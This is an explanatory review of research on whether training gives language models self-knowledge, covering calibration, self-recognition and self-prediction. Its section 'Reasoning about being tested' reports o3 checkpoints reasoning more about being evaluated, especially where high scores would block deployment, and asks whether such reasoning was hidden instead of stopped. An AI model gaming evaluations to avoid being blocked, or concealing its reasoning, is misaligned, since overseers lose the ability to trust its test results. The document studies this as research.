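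Rewards can only select among rollouts the model already writes, so they could improve its confidence by accident only if the better-calibrated rollouts were also right more often. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 rollouts per question from a base model and found too little variety in their confidence for training to use.

Models may have had little individual self-knowledge to lose. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When one model expected to succeed on a question and another didn't, the confident one was barely more likely to do better. Even that advantage disappeared after allowing for differences in the models' overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard but differed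 in how readily they said they could answer. This agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen could predict Llama's correctness better than Llama could.

Models trained to reason tried to solve maths problems to judge whether they could, which made them look like an exception on maths. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they limit to what a model can tell without using the ability in question. But outcome rewards seem well suited to teaching this sort of general habit. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced the habit.

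### Recognising its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured self-knowledge that a model doesn't have to put into words. They reasoned that a model that recognises its own writing may continue it with more certainty than someone else's. They had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave every model all the answers to read and recorded the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable text can't explain this, because every model would then have been most certain about that model's answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was about as certain when reading the post-trained version's answers as when reading other models' answers.

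The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was lower by roughly 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token on a model's own text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared four checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B to find out which kind of training produces the effect. The base model showed almost no effect. After supervised training on demonstrations, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text when the text appeared as the assistant's reply, but less certain when it appeared as a user's message or without chat formatting. DPO extended the effect to all three formats. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap modestly, mostly when the text was not presented as the assistant's reply.

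Most of the effect was already present after supervised training and DPO, which were both off-policy here, so a model can come to recognise its own text without receiving any reward for its own rollouts. This weakens the argument that models learn about themselves because on-policy training uses their own outputs. The argument could still be partly right, because reinforcement learning came last and nobody trained a version that skipped the earlier stages. Asvin G. and Lindsey accept that on-policy rewards might produce a different form of recognition from the one they measured.

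A model may also need very little self-modelling to recognise its own text. The network represents how surprising each token is, given the prediction it has just made. A model's own text tends to be unsurprising because the model sampled it from those predictions. When the researchers pushed the network's activations towards low surprise, the network became more certain about the next token, and pushing towards high surprise made it less certain. Even the base model became more certain as it wrote at a low temperature, which favours its most likely tokens. Post-training could therefore have strengthened an existing response to surprise without teaching the model anything about its habits or abilities.

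Llama-3.1-70B could also report when the researchers had written the opening of its answer, such as when they asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model seemed to compare this opening with a topic it had already chosen while reading the prompt. When the researchers changed the stored topic to match the opening, the model almost always stopped reporting the interference. This mechanism was separate from the response to surprise, so implicit recognition of a text and an explicit report about it can each occur without the other. The researchers tested only the finished model, so it is unclear which stage of training gave it the ability.

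### Reasoning about being tested

The largest measured change during reinforcement learning is in how often a model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 from training that targeted its capabilities, before any safety training. None of the training tasks tested alignment. On separate alignment evaluations, the share of rollouts whose reasoning mentioned being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

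Several controls help to narrow down the cause:

- On capabilities evaluations, the rate stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started to mention alignment tests everywhere.
- A broader category, reasoning about any scoring or oversight outside the story of the task, rose on both kinds of evaluation. In one environment it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.
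- One environment had two versions. In one, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version.
- When asked afterwards to tell real interactions from evaluations, the model did not become significantly better at it during this training.

The last result matters most for estimating how many bits the rewards had to supply. If the model could already tell tests from real use about as well at the start of training, the rewards only had to make it more inclined to mention the difference, which takes far less information than teaching it the difference.

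*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 models mentioned a possible test in their written reasoning over the course of training, using 444 safety prompts with eight rollouts each. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. Supervised training raised it substantially, DPO cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about 1.5 times on average over that stage.

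Much of the earlier rise came from the model copying its supervised demonstrations. Among safety prompts that appeared in both datasets, 21% of those demonstrations mentioned a possible test. Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check the reinforcement learning stage in the same way, because its rollouts aren't public. In OLMo, DPO also spread recognition of the model's own text while suppressing talk of being tested, so self-knowledge isn't a single quantity that training raises or lowers.

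All these figures measure what a model writes, which can change even if what it has worked out does not. After o3's later training, the share of rollouts containing reasoning about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one environment and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in another. OpenAI has not yet established whether the model in the first environment stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

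Awareness of being tested is self-locating information, in Carlsmith's sense, and a form of self-knowledge. But a model could recognise every test it took without knowing which problems it gets wrong, such as long multiplication, or how it would respond to a changed prompt.

### Acting on a stated belief

A model may also work something out, write it down, and then fail to act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in games where an agent has to gather evidence before answering. In one game, an object is under one of four cups. The agent lifts one cup at a time, and before each move it writes down which answers are still possible.

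Depending on the model and the game, the untrained agents guessed too soon on 3–68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own note still listed several possibilities.

An outcome reward should discourage guessing on average, because with two cups left, a guess wins half the time, while lifting one cup reveals the answer and takes only a little more time. But it also rewards lucky guesses and penalizes careful searches that end badly. In practice, agents trained on outcome rewards did worse on average than untrained ones.

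Sin and colleagues then scored each move separately. The simulator uses the rules of the game to calculate how likely each answer is given what the agent has seen. The new reward favoured moves that made sense on that evidence, whether or not they turned out to be right. It never scored the written note. Performance improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1% on average. The agents now gave answers that contradicted their own notes on only 0.1–2.2% of the relevant turns.

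The agents improved by waiting until they had seen enough evidence to answer, since their answers were no more accurate than before at a given level of evidence. Their notes were not consistently more accurate either. Training mostly connected the agents' decisions to beliefs they could already state. This supports the idea that rewards can bring latent knowledge into use, though these rewards were dense, and the beliefs were about the game rather than the agents' own abilities.

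### Rewarding the model's estimate of itself

The other reward that Damani and colleagues used does concern the model's abilities. The model states a confidence *q* along with its answer, and its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 60% earns 0.36 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.20. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chances.

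This reward can take many values, but it carries no more outside information than an ordinary outcome reward. The rollout already contains *q*, so each episode has only two possible rewards, one for each verdict, and provides at most one bit. Yet on HotpotQA, discrimination was 0.69, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary outcome reward, and calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37. Discrimination was nearly as good on datasets that weren't used in training. A shortage of bits therefore can't explain why the ordinary outcome reward failed to teach the model when to doubt itself, since the same verdicts were enough once the reward depended on the model's estimate.

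Ma and colleagues also used GRPO's group average. They trained the tokens that state a confidence to match a combination of that average and the individual answer's correctness, and trained the reasoning tokens on correctness alone. Accuracy rose about as much as with ordinary GRPO, and calibration error fell from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128.

Other targeted methods have produced similar results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained models only through yes-or-no answers about their own knowledge. After training, the models' underlying confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of about 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained on a single set of factual questions and found that the improvement carried over to maths problems.

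### Rewarding predictions of behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested models' predictions about themselves with nine kinds of question, covering much more than their chance of being right.

| What the model has to say | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Whether a given change to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| How likely the change is to alter its answer | Probability |
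| Which of three changes is most likely to alter its answer | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt would affect its output most if removed | Choice |
| An edit to the prompt that would change its answer | Text |
| What its full output would be | Text |
| How often some feature, such as a keyword, would appear in its output | Probability |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| How confident it was in its answer to a prompt | Number |

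The correct response comes from running the model and seeing what it does. Only the question about whether the model answers correctly needs an outside answer key. The other questions are almost entirely about facts that the weights already determine.

Strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem, but answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts after researchers added a short misleading statement. When asked separately whether the statement would change its answer, it said no. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would call one of Python's built-in functions, because that is the usual way to write it, but only one of its five programs did. It had apparently predicted what a typical programmer would do.

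A raw score on this kind of test can overstate how well a model predicts its own behaviour. If changes to the prompt alter its answers only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore define skill as the model's score minus the score of a simple rule based only on the overall pattern of the model's behaviour. A skill of zero means the model predicts no better than this rule, and a negative skill means it predicts worse.

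They then trained three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning on these questions. The reward was the raw score plus a bonus for using the right format. For Llama, each kind of question had between 1,088 and 1,275 training examples. Training on the full mixture raised all three models' average skill on four held-out datasets. It also helped smaller and larger versions of Qwen3.

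Reinforcement learning on one kind of question often improved performance on others, though unevenly. Supervised training on the same data did not transfer reliably, and its benefits collapsed on kinds of question left out of training. In a harder test, the researchers trained models only to predict how a judge would score them in a long conversation after a change to an earlier turn. This improved Llama and GPT-OSS-20B on the main benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

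These gains came from at most 1,275 yes-or-no labels, which hold at most 1,275 bits however many times training repeats them. That is less than a third of the 4,000 bits in the table of success rates, so training must have improved some general way of predicting behaviour. The improvement on new datasets fits this explanation.

The models seem to have mostly learned how language models tend to react to prompts, so their general method may not be introspection. Zeng and colleagues tested for private access by asking trained models to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own, and Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Qwen is the stronger model, though, so its general ability may have hidden a small private advantage on Llama's side. An own-model advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of question.

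A model that predicts itself from such general rules still has a useful self-model. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model would develop one if it were rewarded only for solving problems, because the researchers asked about the model's behaviour in every episode and scored the answer. The few bits of information the reward provided were all used to train self-prediction.

### Self-reports that keep up with behaviour

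Zeng and colleagues took most of their labels from the model before training. They expected this to be good enough because the model's ordinary behaviour changed little, and updating the labels during training made no significant difference. In a longer training run the labels would go out of date, and a model trained on them might describe its earlier behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's explanations of its behaviour can keep up with changes in that behaviour, even when it is trained on explanations of its old behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers to multiple-choice questions containing a hint would change without the hint. The training was supervised, with fixed labels from the original model and a penalty for changing its ordinary answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called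 for different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a test of whether it would flatter users and 63% in a test of whether it would refuse requests.

Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. In another experiment, the researchers relabelled the data at every step and deliberately made some labels wrong. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched it, but not when only 60% did. This threshold can't be universal. Labels from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, yet Qwen trained on those labels still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps another model's systematic differences do less harm than random errors.

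The model could also explain behaviour that the labels had never covered. Guo and colleagues taught it to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of these questions. A model with only the explanation training predicted these answers no better than chance, so general knowledge of how models react to hints was not enough.

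The most likely reason is that the model reused the computation behind its answers to produce its explanations. When the researchers altered activations at different points in the network, the effects on the answer and the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. If the computation is shared, the self-report would change whenever the behaviour did, without new labels.

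This could help keep self-knowledge from going out of date during reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues added only supervised training on other data, not outcome rewards. A long run of reinforcement learning might change behaviour too much or too quickly for the connection to survive. If it did survive, rewards for solving problems would also keep the model's predictions about itself up to date, without needing to carry any extra information about the model.
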